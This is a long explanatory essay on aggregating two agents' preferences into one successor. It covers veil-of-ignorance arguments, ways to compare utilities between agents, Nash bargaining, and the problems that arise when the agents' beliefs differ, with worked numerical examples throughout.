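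A chooser behind the veil could treat its identity and the state of the world as a single gamble. In this example it would choose D, but Nebel argues that reasoning from behind the veil also leads to choices that everyone opposes. Suppose one option gives Ann 0.4 and Bob 1. The other gives Ann a 60% chance of 1 and otherwise nothing, and gives Bob 0.99. Ann squares her 60% chance, values the gamble at 0.36, and prefers the first option, as does Bob. Using the same rule, the chooser values the first option at 0.55 and the second at about 0.63. Ann would get 0.4 for certain under the first option, but the chooser might be either Ann or Bob, so it treats 0.4 as the worse outcome of a gamble and values the option less.

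How much this matters depends on the degree of caution. The earlier choice was between a coin toss, worth an expected 0.5 to each agent, and a compromise worth 0.4 to each. A chooser who squares the chances values the toss at 0.25 and so picks the compromise, although both P and T prefer the toss. A chooser who shrinks the half-chance only to 0.46 picks the toss, and would go against both agents only if the compromise were worth between 0.46 and 0.5 to each. That chooser is still cautious enough to select the equal outcome in the two-region example. Mild caution can therefore give P and T equality there and will rarely leave them much worse off elsewhere.

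Buchak's chooser and the ignorant observer evaluate the lottery over weights differently. If Buchak's chooser squares the chances and treats the draw and its own identity as one gamble, it values the lottery at only about 0.31, compared with 0.375 for the unequal deal. It would insist on a design that guarantees the equal outcome. P and T would therefore need to know why they are being cautious, as well as how cautious to be, before deciding whether a lottery is good enough.

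### Caution about unknown odds

Stefánsson argues that ambiguity aversion is a form of risk aversion. Someone who prefers the fair coin prefers a certain chance of one half to a spread of possible chances, 0 or 1, with the same average, just as someone who dislikes risk prefers a certain amount to a spread of amounts with the same average. If Buchak is right that the parties should be as cautious as is reasonable, and reasonable people often avoid unknown odds, then the parties should avoid them too.

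He applies a decision theory in which people can care about chances themselves as well as about results, which leads to a kind of egalitarianism. A person's being well off is worth less if half the population is badly off than if everyone is well off, even if nobody minds the inequality. For P and T, P's 0.9 would count for less because T has only 0.2. Neither agent cares about that inequality, so an observer who reasoned this way would be bringing a value of its own to the merger.

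Stefánsson leaves open whether to accept the egalitarian result or to reject one of the premises behind it, such as the idea that choices behind the veil reveal what is fair. He also suggests that an argument so sensitive to subtle modelling choices can't settle the debate. The two-region example fits this suggestion, since lowering a weight from 0.5 to 0.47 switches the choice from Harsanyi's outcome to the equal one.

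Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, tries to avoid choosing a decision rule. Instead of comparing fixed distributions, he models an economy in which people respond to incentives. He finds that when people's productive abilities differ enough, a utilitarian system leaves everyone better off than Rawls's principles would. The parties can then choose the utilitarian system without any view about probabilities or risk. This argument doesn't apply to P and T, because their regions have fixed yields, so moving from the equal outcome to (0.9, 0.2) always leaves T worse off.

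### What people choose behind a veil

In 1987, Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey published the best-known experiments that put people in situations resembling the veil. Small groups of students had to agree on a principle for distributing income before they learned which income they would receive. Most groups chose to maximise the average income while guaranteeing a minimum, and hardly any chose Rawls's difference principle. The principle most groups chose resembles the restricted utility that Rawls had compared with his own principle.

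*Decisions behind the veil* describes a later experiment that also offered subjects Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity. The experiment could detect whether people rank one principle strictly above another, as Rawls did. Subjects widely supported both utilitarianism and fair opportunity, but they gave utilitarianism strict priority, the reverse of Rawls's order.

These results count against any claim that ordinary people naturally give the worst-off absolute priority once they don't know their own place. They are much weaker evidence about whether Harsanyi was right. Suppose a group must choose between incomes of 0 and 40 and incomes of 10 and 25, with an even chance of each position. Someone whose utility is the square root of their income will choose the second pair, even though its average is lower, because 10 matters much more to a person with nothing than an extra 15 does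 to a person with 25. We would therefore expect many people who maximise expected utility to prefer a guaranteed minimum income. To distinguish Harsanyi's theory from Buchak's, an experimenter would have to measure each subject's utilities first and then offer distributions of utility, not money.

Laboratory experiments also impose only a thin veil of ignorance. Subjects know their own tastes, including their tolerance for risk, and the experiment hardly affects their lives afterwards. Rawls's parties don't know their tastes or their tolerance for risk, and they choose for a lifetime, so his argument from the strains of commitment remains largely untested.

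Even a perfect experiment would show only what people choose, whereas Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about what it is rational to choose. If most subjects preferred the fair coin, Harsanyi could still say they were mistaken. The evidence matters more to Buchak and Stefánsson because they appeal to the range of attitudes that reasonable people have. A widespread attitude that survives careful reflection has some claim to be reasonable.

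## How to compare the utilities of unlike agents

Every result for the two regions so far uses scales from 0 to 1, but a scale from 0 to 2 would represent T's preferences just as well.

With T's utilities doubled, giving region 1 to P and region 2 to T is worth 0.9 to P and 0.4 to T, a total of 1.3, while making thumbtacks everywhere has a total of 2. A successor with equal weights therefore switches from this split to making only thumbtacks. A successor that maximises the lower utility instead gives P more of region 1. Before the doubling, it gave each agent 9/17, or about 0.53. Now it gives each agent 0.72, which is only 0.36 on T's old scale.

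### What a ranking of gambles leaves out

Sen raised this problem for Harsanyi in 1976, and John Weymark later set it out formally. *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) restates the argument. Utilitarians add up gains and losses, so they need to know when one party's gain is as large as another's loss. Harsanyi's theorems start from each party's ranking of gambles, which doesn't include that comparison. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent the ranking conveniently, but the cubes of the expected utilities would represent it just as well. The aggregation theorem therefore doesn't establish whether equal weights treat the parties equally. Harsanyi's observer does make the missing comparison, but two impartial observers may make it differently.

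One response is to infer the comparison from the group's own choices. Karni and Weymark attribute this approach to the economist Ken Binmore, and to Tilman Börgers and Yan-Min Choo. If a successor is indifferent about how to divide region 1, it is willing to take 0.8 from T to give P 0.9, so it treats those two amounts as equal. An onlooker can learn the successor's weights this way, but the method doesn't help P and T choose them.

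The choice of units can also lead a successor to give everything to one party. A successor that adds up utilities will favour a utility monster, which gains far more utility from resources than anyone else does. A successor that maximises the lowest utility will instead keep giving resources to a creature so hard to please that a whole universe of them barely raises its utility above zero, because that creature is always the worst off.

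T could be either monster with the same preferences. If T's scale ran from 0 to a billion, an equally weighted sum would produce only thumbtacks, while maximin would leave T with almost nothing. If it ran from 0 to 0.01, the sum would give T nothing, while maximin would give T about 99% of its maximum and P about 1%. So T would gain by exaggerating its scale under the sum and understating it under maximin. The parties need a way to set the scale that T can't manipulate.

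### Equal ranges

The scale from 0 to 1 is the oldest candidate. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, the literature is vague about its origin, though the economist Kenneth Arrow credited it to Abraham Kaplan in 1951, apparently based on a conversation. Adding up utilities on this scale is called relative utilitarianism.

Karni and Weymark derive it by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's. They measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another by converting each into an equivalent chance of that person's best outcome and taking the difference. To P, (0.9, 0.2) is as good as a 90% chance of paperclips everywhere, with nothing for it otherwise, and halving each region is as good as a 50% chance. P therefore prefers (0.9, 0.2) by 0.4. T prefers the equal split, by 0.3.

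Under their impartiality axiom, if two parties have opposite and equally strong preferences between two gambles and everyone else is indifferent, the group must be indifferent too.

The proof for P and T is short. P prefers paperclips everywhere to thumbtacks everywhere with strength 1, and T has the opposite preference with the same strength, so the group must be indifferent. The merger weights are therefore 50-50, as they are under Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's principle of impartiality.

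With more parties, Karni and Weymark assume that for each party there is a pair of gambles between which only that party has a preference. Mixing one such pair for each of two parties, with the stronger preference scaled down until the two match, creates an evenly balanced conflict to which every other party is indifferent. The axiom then requires the two parties to have equal weights. Repeating this for every pair of parties makes all the weights equal.

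Karni and Weymark show that equal weights don't require Mongin's anonymity condition, because information about strength of preference can replace it. But their argument depends mostly on how they measure that strength. They consider measuring one person's strength of preference by the square root of the difference in chances and another's by its cube, which nothing in the two people's preferences rules out. They defend their own measure as natural and simple, but concede that this defence is contentious. Their measure treats everybody as equally capable of well-being, which they regard as an ethical assumption rather than a fact about people. They don't claim that their result gives a compelling reason to use relative utilitarianism.

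They also point out that discovering a new option can wrongly change how the successor ranks the old ones. Suppose P learns of a third way to use the universe, which would give it 1.25 times its former maximum and T nothing. P's scale must now stretch to include this option, so the old deal falls from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.72, 0.2), and its total falls from 1.1 to 0.92. Thumbtacks everywhere still totals 1. The successor now ranks thumbtacks everywhere above the old deal, although neither has changed, because P's discovery has made its other preferences count for less.

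An option that nobody wants can have the same effect. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) considers a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, and treats the theories as parties with conflicting interests. In one example, the administrator of a charitable fund is undecided between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

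| Application | Value if all animals count | Value if only humans count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| eradicating a disease of humans and animals | 15 | 9 |
| injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the administrator finds the two theories equally likely, puts both on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds the scores. Without the rat project, eradication scores 1.4 and cash scores 1, so eradication wins. The rat project stretches the first theory's scale so far that the difference between 10 and 15 nearly disappears. Cash now scores about 1.86 and eradication about 1.83. Including an application that both theories rank last or joint last has changed the administrator's decision.

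Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the scale using only options on the Pareto frontier. This removes the influence of the rat project, but not that of P's new option, which is on the frontier.

The method gives no answer if an agent has no best outcome. If P values each paperclip as much as the last, and there is no limit to how many it might make, no outcome can be given utility 1. Karni and Weymark avoid this problem by assuming a finite list of alternatives. Real resources are presumably finite, but the limit may be unknown. Suppose there is a tiny chance that unknown physics would allow a billion times more paperclips than the known universe does. If P's scale has to reach that high, everything P could achieve in the known universe fits into a billionth of it. A rival that wants only a fixed collection of thumbtacks keeps its old scale, so it gets both regions whenever it still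 needs them.

The agents could replace P's utility function with one that levels off, but that would change what P wants. With the new function, P would turn down some gambles on huge numbers of paperclips that it would otherwise accept, so it would be merging on behalf of an agent with different preferences.

### Equal spread

Comparing utilities using only the best and worst outcomes ignores everything in between. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory that sorts every act into right or wrong. The utilitarian scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. If both theories get the same range, a lie that the second theory counts as wrong is as bad on that theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Sophie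 therefore may not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even though she is almost certain she should.

Agents can differ in the same way. Dai's staple maker either reaches its 60% target or fails, so any decision that affects it puts its whole scale at stake, whereas P usually has a small fraction of its scale at stake.

The proposed remedy is to give all the utility functions the same variance, a measure of how far the values typically lie from their average. The argument rests on the principle of equal say, that each party should have the same influence on the result. An agent that is indifferent between all options has no influence on the sum of utilities, so we can measure an agent's influence by how far its utilities are from complete indifference.

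In the two-region example, there are four ways to assign whole regions. P's utilities for them are 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and T's are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. If we treat each list as the coordinates of a point, the nearest point of complete indifference to both is 0.5 for every option. P's point is about 0.91 away from it and T's about 0.82. To give them equal say, we stretch T's scale by about 10% relative to P's. This does not change the outcome, because the successor would switch to thumbtacks everywhere only if T's scale grew by more than 12.5%.

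But there are other ways to measure distance, and the result depends on which one the parties use.

| Measure of distance | Quantity made equal | Stretch in T's scale | Successor's choice with equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| largest single difference | range | none | (0.9, 0.2) |
| ordinary straight-line distance | variance | about 10% | (0.9, 0.2), narrowly |
| sum of the differences | average deviation from the median | 12.5% | a tie between (0.9, 0.2) and (0, 1) |

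The case for the straight-line distance rests partly on mathematical taste, because that distance treats every direction in the space alike. A separate argument is based on voting power, measured as how much an agent would gain, in expectation, if its weight rose slightly. Variance is the only scale that makes this gain equal for all agents when the gain is also measured on that scale. This gives variance some independent support, but the argument still assumes that the parties want equal influence.

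The parties must also decide which options to include when they calculate the scales. Suppose the successor recalculates the scales for every decision and takes the regions one at a time. In region 1, P's utility can vary from 0 to 0.9 and T's from 0 to 0.8, and equalising either the ranges or the variances produces an exact tie. Region 2 is also a tie, so the successor has no reason to let each agent have the region it values relatively more.

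With three agents, rescaling each agent's utilities to run from 0 to 1 over the available options can give the successor cyclic preferences. When there are only two options, each agent's favourite scores 1 and the other scores 0, so adding the scores amounts to a majority vote. If one agent ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

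Setting one scale for all possible decisions avoids both problems. But the parties then have to list the decisions that might arise and give each a probability, and remote possibilities can affect the scale. Suppose T also cares intensely whether the Milky Way contains an odd number of stars, which no agent can affect. If the list includes cases with odd and even numbers of stars, the variance of T's utility grows, and its wish for thumbtacks counts for less once we equalise the variances. And if the chance that P could make a given number of paperclips halves each time the number doubles, without limit, P's variance is infinite and variance normalisation fails too.

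Agents that can't communicate have a special reason to want a rule of this kind. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that if we take the values of distant civilisations into account, those who reason as we do are more likely to take ours into account. These agents would share a weighted sum of utilities, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* calls a compromise utility function. They can't bargain over its units, so each must be able to work them out alone. Variance makes this easier because it can be calculated from one agent's utilities at a time. But Oesterheld claims only that we can get at least weak evidence about what distant agents value, and an estimate of the variance of their utilities would be no better than that evidence.

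P and T can talk, and they may not care whether a scale correctly compares their successes. They could treat it as a convention for reaching an agreement, and then they wouldn't need to settle on a scale before choosing an outcome. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* separates scales that depend only on one agent's utilities, such as range and variance, from scales that may depend on all the agents. The best-known bargaining rules are of the second kind.

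### Multiplying the gains

John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) contrasts this "contractualist" method with adding utilities, which many fields treat as the obvious and theory-neutral way to combine them.

Take a fallback of zero for both agents. On the long edge of the frontier, T's utility is 1 − (8/9)*u*_P, so the agents maximise

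*u*_P × (1 − (8/9)*u*_P),

which is greatest when *u*_P = 9/16. The Nash bargaining solution is therefore (0.5625, 0.5). P gets five eighths of region 1, and T gets the rest of it along with all of region 2.

Doubling all of T's numbers doubles the product for every option, so the same option remains best. The table gives each result on the original scales.

| Rule | T's scale runs from 0 to 1 | T's scale runs from 0 to 2 |
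| --- | --- | --- |
| equally weighted sum | (0.9, 0.2) | (0, 1) |
| maximin over utilities | (0.53, 0.53) | (0.72, 0.36) |
| product of gains | (0.5625, 0.5) | (0.5625, 0.5) |

Neither monster can dominate the product of utilities, because only proportional changes in utility affect it. At the equal outcome, giving P another hundredth of region 1 would raise P's utility by 1.7% and lower T's by 1.5%, so the product would rise. At (0.5625, 0.5), the same transfer would raise P's utility and lower T's by the same 1.6%, so the agents stop there.

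There is also a sense in which this outcome reconciles Harsanyi with the maximin rule. Rescale each agent's utilities so that the Nash solution gives it exactly 1, which means multiplying P's numbers by 16/9 and T's by 2. The main outcomes then look like this:

| Outcome | P, rescaled | T, rescaled | Sum | Lower of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash solution | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| region 1 to P, region 2 to T | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 |
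| everything to T | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| each region halved | 0.89 | 1 | 1.89 | 0.89 |
| everything to P | 1.78 | 0 | 1.78 | 0 |

On these scales, the agents' utilities never sum to more than 2, and no outcome gives both agents more than 1. The Nash solution is therefore optimal under both the equally weighted sum and maximin.

This works for any frontier. Suppose some attainable outcome had a sum above 2 on the new scales. The agents could mix a little of it into the Nash solution. Since both utilities start at 1, their product would change by about the sum of the two small changes, which is positive. But the Nash solution already maximizes the product, so no such outcome exists.

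The sum alone does not select the Nash solution, because every point along the edge has the same sum. The parties can also find these scales only after they have found the outcome, so the scales don't independently justify it. But the scales do show that anyone who objects to maximizing the product because it neglects total utility or the worst-off must have a different scale in mind, and should be able to defend it.

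The usual argument for the product requires that changing an agent's units make no difference, and that the agents treat symmetrical positions alike and waste nothing. They must also make the same choice if someone removes options they would not have chosen. Suppose that, on the rescaled numbers, P and T could reach every pair of utilities that adds up to 2 or less. The situation would be symmetrical, so they should choose (1, 1). The two regions offer only part of this set, but they include (1, 1), so P and T should still choose it.

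The last step is open to question, because P could get as much as 2 in the larger set but at most 1.78 in the real one. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in the 1950s that a bargainer's highest attainable utility affects what it can reasonably aspire to, even if nobody expects it to get that much. Someone who agrees may prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. With a fallback of zero, this solution is (9/17, 9/17), the same as maximin on scales from 0 to 1.

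The product has another connection with equality. The outcome (0.5625, 0.5) is also what P and T reached when they started with equal wealth and traded at market prices. This happens because, when both agents get a fixed amount of utility from each unit of a resource, trading from equal wealth always maximises the product of their utilities.

The shares can also be unequal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each gain to a power, in their case a person's credence in each moral theory. With exponents of 0.6 for P and 0.4 for T, the result is (0.675, 0.4). This is closer to what most people would expect from a "60-40 mix" than the weighted sum, which gives T only 0.2 at 60-40 and nothing at 70-30. A small increase in P's exponent always reduces T's utility only slightly.

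### What the product gives up

A successor that multiplied the agents' expected utilities would violate the independence axiom. If it had to choose between making only paperclips and making only thumbtacks, it would keep tossing a coin, like the earlier successor that never made a paperclip.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count the violation as an objection in itself, since any rule that really differs from maximising a weighted sum must break some axiom of expected utility. P and T can also avoid the violation with a lottery over weights. Drawing equal weights with probability 5/8 and 40-60 weights with probability 3/8 gives them expected utilities of exactly 0.5625 and 0.5.

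The two philosophers worry more about another effect of multiplying. They describe James, who can't decide whether poverty or animal welfare matters more and wants to split his donation. Splitting it maximises the product, but a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole sum scores just as highly. They doubt that people like James would be equally happy with the toss, and conclude that the product supports compromise for the wrong reason. This objection doesn't apply in the same way to a merger, because P and T maximise expected utility and so are indifferent between a division and a lottery with the same expected result.

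A harder problem for P and T is that the result of maximising the product depends on how they divide up their decisions. If they maximise it separately for each region, they halve both regions and get (0.5, 0.5). They get (0.5625, 0.5) only if they consider the regions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this a problem of small worlds, because nobody can consider every future decision at once and there is no privileged way to divide them up. A weighted sum with fixed weights does not have this problem, since the successor can decide each region separately and still get the best total.

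A merger reduces the difficulty because the agents negotiate once over everything they own. They still have to estimate what the successor will be able to do, and if they are wrong, the weights they chose will produce an outcome they did not intend. A successor that reopened the negotiation would face the same problem each time.

The parties must also agree on the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that, for moral theories, there may be no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They consider several stand-ins, including the worst result each party could get from any option and a lottery in which each party has a chance of dictating the outcome. In the two-region example, the worst-result stand-in gives a fallback of (0, 0). The lottery, with an even chance for each agent, gives (0.5, 0.5) and a Nash solution of about (0.531, 0.528), which is nearly equal.

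If the fallback is the worst of all four applications, the charity administrator's problem returns, and the rat project moves the choice from eradication to cash, as it did on scales from 0 to 1. If the fallback is the worst result on the Pareto frontier, the rat project has no effect.

The fallback for P and T can be a matter of fact, and it affects the terms considerably. If P could secure 0.5 alone and T only 0.2, the solution would be about (0.70, 0.38). The product therefore protects T from an arbitrary choice of units but not from its own weakness, which matters if the fallback is a war that T would probably lose.

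### Real differences in strength

If a bargaining rule's result doesn't depend on the units used to measure each party's utility, it also can't reflect any real difference in how much the parties care. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives an example in which Alice and Bob must divide a pile of tokens. The figures in its discussion imply that there are 100 tokens, and that Alice can exchange each for a penny and Bob for $10 million. If each values money in proportion to its amount, the product of their gains is largest when they get 50 tokens each, which gives Alice 50 cents and Bob $500 million.

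Both could do much better if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice for her share. Splitting the money equally would give each of them $500 million. The payment makes their utilities comparable, at least in money. Without it, nobody can tell whether Bob has a billion times more at stake or just writes his utilities in larger numbers. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets several other utility scales in terms of payment too, for instance by how much an agent would pay to move from the default outcome to one where it controlled every decision.

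One commenter thought that equal payments gave Bob no credit for his far better exchange rate. Another argued that a purely rational Alice should not expect more than a dollar, the most she could get from the tokens alone. A deeper limitation is that willingness to pay measures how much someone wants a thing compared with money, so a rich person may outbid a poor one for something that matters more to the poor one.

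A defender of the product could reply that it does take into account how much an agent cares about one issue compared with others. That is why T gets region 2, which makes up a fifth of T's maximum but only a tenth of P's. Whether T cares more about the whole universe than P does is a separate question, and it may have no answer if all we know about them is their preferences over gambles. With people, we have other evidence, such as pain and need, and a rule that ignored it would be hard to justify.

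Side payments don't settle how to compare the utilities of P and T, because they have no money that both value apart from the regions. They could use one region as the currency, but the weights would depend on which region they chose. P would give up nine units of region 2 for one unit of region 1, and T would give up only four. If they measure utility by how much of region 1 each would accept in exchange, adding the amounts gives P a weight of 8/17. If they use region 2 instead, P's weight is 2/3.

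## When the agents disagree about the facts

Even if P and T agree on how to compare their utilities, they may disagree about the world. Suppose a star may explode before the successor starts work on the two regions. P gives the explosion a probability of 0.9 and T gives it 0.3. This disagreement can matter to the merger even though the explosion would not change what either region yields. The aggregation theorem, which derives a weighted sum from respect for unanimous preferences, assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities, and it fails without that assumption.

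### Why one forecast can't serve both agents

The successor in Harsanyi's theorem maximises expected utility, so it needs its own probability for the explosion. No probability will work, and we can see why by considering choices that matter to only one agent.

Suppose region 2 is used for thumbtacks whatever happens, so T always gets 0.2. The gamble is to make paperclips in region 1 if the star explodes and leave it idle otherwise. The safe plan is to make paperclips in seven ninths of region 1 whether or not the star explodes. P values the gamble at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the safe plan at 0.7, and T is indifferent. By ex-ante Pareto, the successor must choose the gamble, which it will do only if it assigns the explosion a probability above 7/9.

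Now suppose region 1 makes paperclips whatever happens, and the choice concerns region 2. The successor can either make thumbtacks in all of it if the star explodes and leave it idle otherwise, or make thumbtacks in half of it regardless. T values the gamble at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and the safe plan at 0.1, and P is indifferent. The successor must therefore choose the safe plan, so it must assign the explosion a probability below 1/2.

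No probability is both above 7/9 and below 1/2. The only solution is to accept the weaker form of ex-ante Pareto, which allows weights of zero, and ignore one agent completely. Mongin proved in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem fails in this way when beliefs differ. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, traces the problem to a 1979 result by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser.

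Vaguer beliefs help a little. Suppose each agent has a range of probabilities and prefers one option to another only if it is better under every probability in the range. Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that a successor can then give both agents positive weight as long as their ranges overlap. If P's range were 0.5 to 0.95 and T's were 0.2 to 0.6, the successor could use 0.55. But Nakamura shows that if agents find some probabilities in their range more plausible than others, the successor has to ignore at least one agent unless they all share a most plausible probability. Even best guesses of 0.54 and 0.55 would force it to ignore someone. Nakamura notes a similar condition in research on markets, where traders can reach an efficient allocation without betting only if they share a most plausible belief.

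### Weights that follow the evidence

In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell build the bet into the successor. They develop a theorem that Critch first published in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and they drop the requirement that the successor have a single forecast. The parties choose in advance a complete plan for what the successor will do after each thing it might observe, and each party judges the plan by its own beliefs. A plan is Pareto efficient if no other plan would raise one party's expected utility without lowering the other's.

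Since the parties can mix plans at random, every efficient plan maximises a weighted sum, as before, except that each expectation now uses a different set of probabilities. With a starting weight of *w* on P, the plan maximises

*w* × (0.9 × P's utility if the star explodes + 0.1 × P's utility if not) + (1 − *w*) × (0.3 × T's utility if the star explodes + 0.7 × T's utility if not).

The successor can plan for the two cases separately. If the star explodes, it should maximise 0.9*w* × *u*_P + 0.3(1 − *w*) × *u*_T, and if it doesn't, 0.1*w* × *u*_P + 0.7(1 − *w*) × *u*_T. The successor multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what the successor has observed. Critch and Russell prove that this holds for any finite sequence of observations and actions. The successor must also use each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action will serve that party. If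 the parties have the same beliefs, the ratio of the weights doesn't change, and the result is Harsanyi's fixed sum.

Starting from equal weights, the example works out as follows.

| | Star explodes | Star doesn't explode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P's weight times its probability | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| T's weight times its probability | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |
| New merger weights (P, T) | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.125, 0.875 |
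| What the successor does | paperclips everywhere | thumbtacks everywhere |

Before the event, P expects 0.9 and T expects 0.7. Fixed equal weights would give them 0.9 and 0.2, so by their own beliefs P is no worse off and T is much better off. P could ask for a share of the gain. If it got a ninth of region 1 when the star doesn't explode, it would expect 0.91 and T would still expect about 0.64.

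In Critch and Russell's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 27. No fixed weights can achieve this, because the robot would then either halve the cake or give it all to the same person whatever its colour, except when options tie, which doesn't help.

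Small differences in forecasting skill add up over time. Suppose P gives each of 100 independent events a probability of 60%, T gives each 50%, and 60 of them happen. The ratio of P's weight to T's grows by a factor of 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5, so if they started with equal weights, P now has roughly 88% and T 12%. If the successor hasn't yet used the regions, it will make paperclips in both.

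The theorem leaves the starting weights open, since a plan that serves only P is also efficient. It assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and doesn't want to revise its own in response. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* lists the incentive to misreport beliefs, which is serious in our example, among the unsolved problems. If T claims a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.3, the weights after an explosion are 0.6 and 0.4, so T keeps region 2. If the star doesn't explode, T still gets everything. By its true beliefs, T now expects 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.76, while P expects only 0.81, less than under fixed weights.

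### An agreement that hides a bet

P and T agree to the moving weights for opposite reasons. P thinks the star will probably explode, and T thinks it probably won't. Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity" in 1997, as Pivato and Tchouante (2024) recount in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. People can differ in both their aims and their beliefs, and the differences can cancel out, so that they agree without a shared reason.

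No single probability of an explosion would justify the deal to both agents. If the true chance is *q*, the bet is worth *q* to P and 1 − *q* to T. P does at least as well as under fixed weights only if *q* is at least 0.9, and T only if *q* is at most 0.8. So at least one of them is making a mistake by accepting, though neither can tell which. Each also expects its own weight to rise from 0.5 to an average of about 0.69, and they can't both be right.

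The bet also lowers the sum of the two utilities from 1.1 under fixed weights to 1, and it leaves one agent with nothing, whether or not the star explodes. The drop is larger with the cake, where Alice and Bob get 40 between them if they halve it and 30 if they bet. An outsider who wants the merger to go well for both agents has good reason to object to the bet.

Critch and Russell's practical argument is that the parties are less likely to build rival systems if the contract lets each side bet on its own beliefs. They add that the parties must still be willing to honour the contract after the successor has settled the bets. This is hard to ensure if the loser can still resist, but it matters less if the agents have already handed everything over.

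It also seems odd to reward good forecasting with more influence over how the universe is used. P's accuracy about stars is a reason to trust its predictions, but it doesn't make paperclips more valuable. The theorem doesn't assume that better forecasters deserve more influence, however. The weights shift because T gave up influence in the case it thought unlikely in exchange for influence in the case it thought likely.

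### Counting fewer agreements

Economists who reject such bets usually weaken ex-ante Pareto so that it no longer covers them. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that a group should respect unanimity only when its members agree on the probabilities of the events involved. They proved that the group must then maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities, using a weighted average of their probabilities. A successor that followed this rule might put the chance of an explosion at 0.6. It would have fixed weights and would ignore the star when dividing the regions.

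Averaging has the technical flaw that the successor's forecast depends on whether it averages before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose a telescope reading arrives that is four times as likely if the star is about to explode. P's probability rises to about 0.97 and T's to about 0.63, with an average of 0.80. But a successor that started from 0.6, the average of their earlier probabilities, and used the same reading would reach 0.86. Franz Dietrich's 2021 version avoids this discrepancy by using a geometric average.

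Pivato and Tchouante raise a more serious objection, that people may agree on a probability only because each of them lacks some information. In a simplified version of their example, the state of the world is A, B or C. P has learned that it isn't B, and gives A a probability of 3/4 and C 1/4. T has learned that it isn't A, and gives B 3/4 and C 1/4. Both therefore give "A or B" a probability of 3/4, and both prefer a plan that works in those states to one that works in C. But their combined information implies that the state is C, so a successor that respected their agreement would choose a plan that is certain to fail.

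Their remedy is to separate the ethical question of how much each party counts from the factual question of what to believe. For the ethical question, they count unanimity only for gambles on events to which people with very different beliefs assign nearly the same probabilities. P and T might disagree widely about how bright a star is, for example, but both give a chance of about one in ten to each possible value of the twentieth decimal digit of its brightness. Under mild conditions, respecting unanimity about such gambles is enough to derive a weighted sum of utilities, and it doesn't restrict the group's beliefs. Private information also does little harm here, because learning more about the star hardly changes anyone's odds on that digit.

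Pivato and Tchouante use a separate condition for the factual question. It counts unanimity only for gambles between two results that everyone ranks the same way, such as 9/17 each and halving the regions, where P and T both prefer the first. If everyone maximises expected utility, the group's probabilities must then be a weighted average of its members'. Neither condition requires the successor to accept the bet on the star, since the agents disagree about the odds and rank the two prizes in opposite orders. But missing information is still a problem for the condition on beliefs. Any average of P's and T's forecasts gives C a probability of 1/4, so the agents would need to share what they know before averaging.

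Another test is whether an agreement survives an exchange of beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) extends an earlier condition of this kind to parties whose beliefs are ranges of probabilities. The group must follow a unanimous preference if each party would still hold it using any party's beliefs. The bet on the star fails this test, because by T's forecast it is worth only 0.3 to P. The parties' aims may differ, as long as their agreement doesn't depend on their different forecasts.

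Kurata and Nakamura also show that sharing a range of beliefs doesn't prevent spurious agreement. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare the status quo, worth 0 to each, with a reform. In one state of the world, the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other the numbers are reversed. Both think the chance of Ann's good state could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Neither will judge the status quo at least as good as the reform, because the reform is better for Ann if the chance is 0.8 and better for Bob if it is 0.2. If the group must avoid any judgment that neither of them will make, it can't judge the status quo at least as good either. But the reform leaves the two of them worse off by 40 in total whichever state occurs. A rule of this kind forces the group to ignore somebody's aims unless everyone whose aims count has the same single probability.

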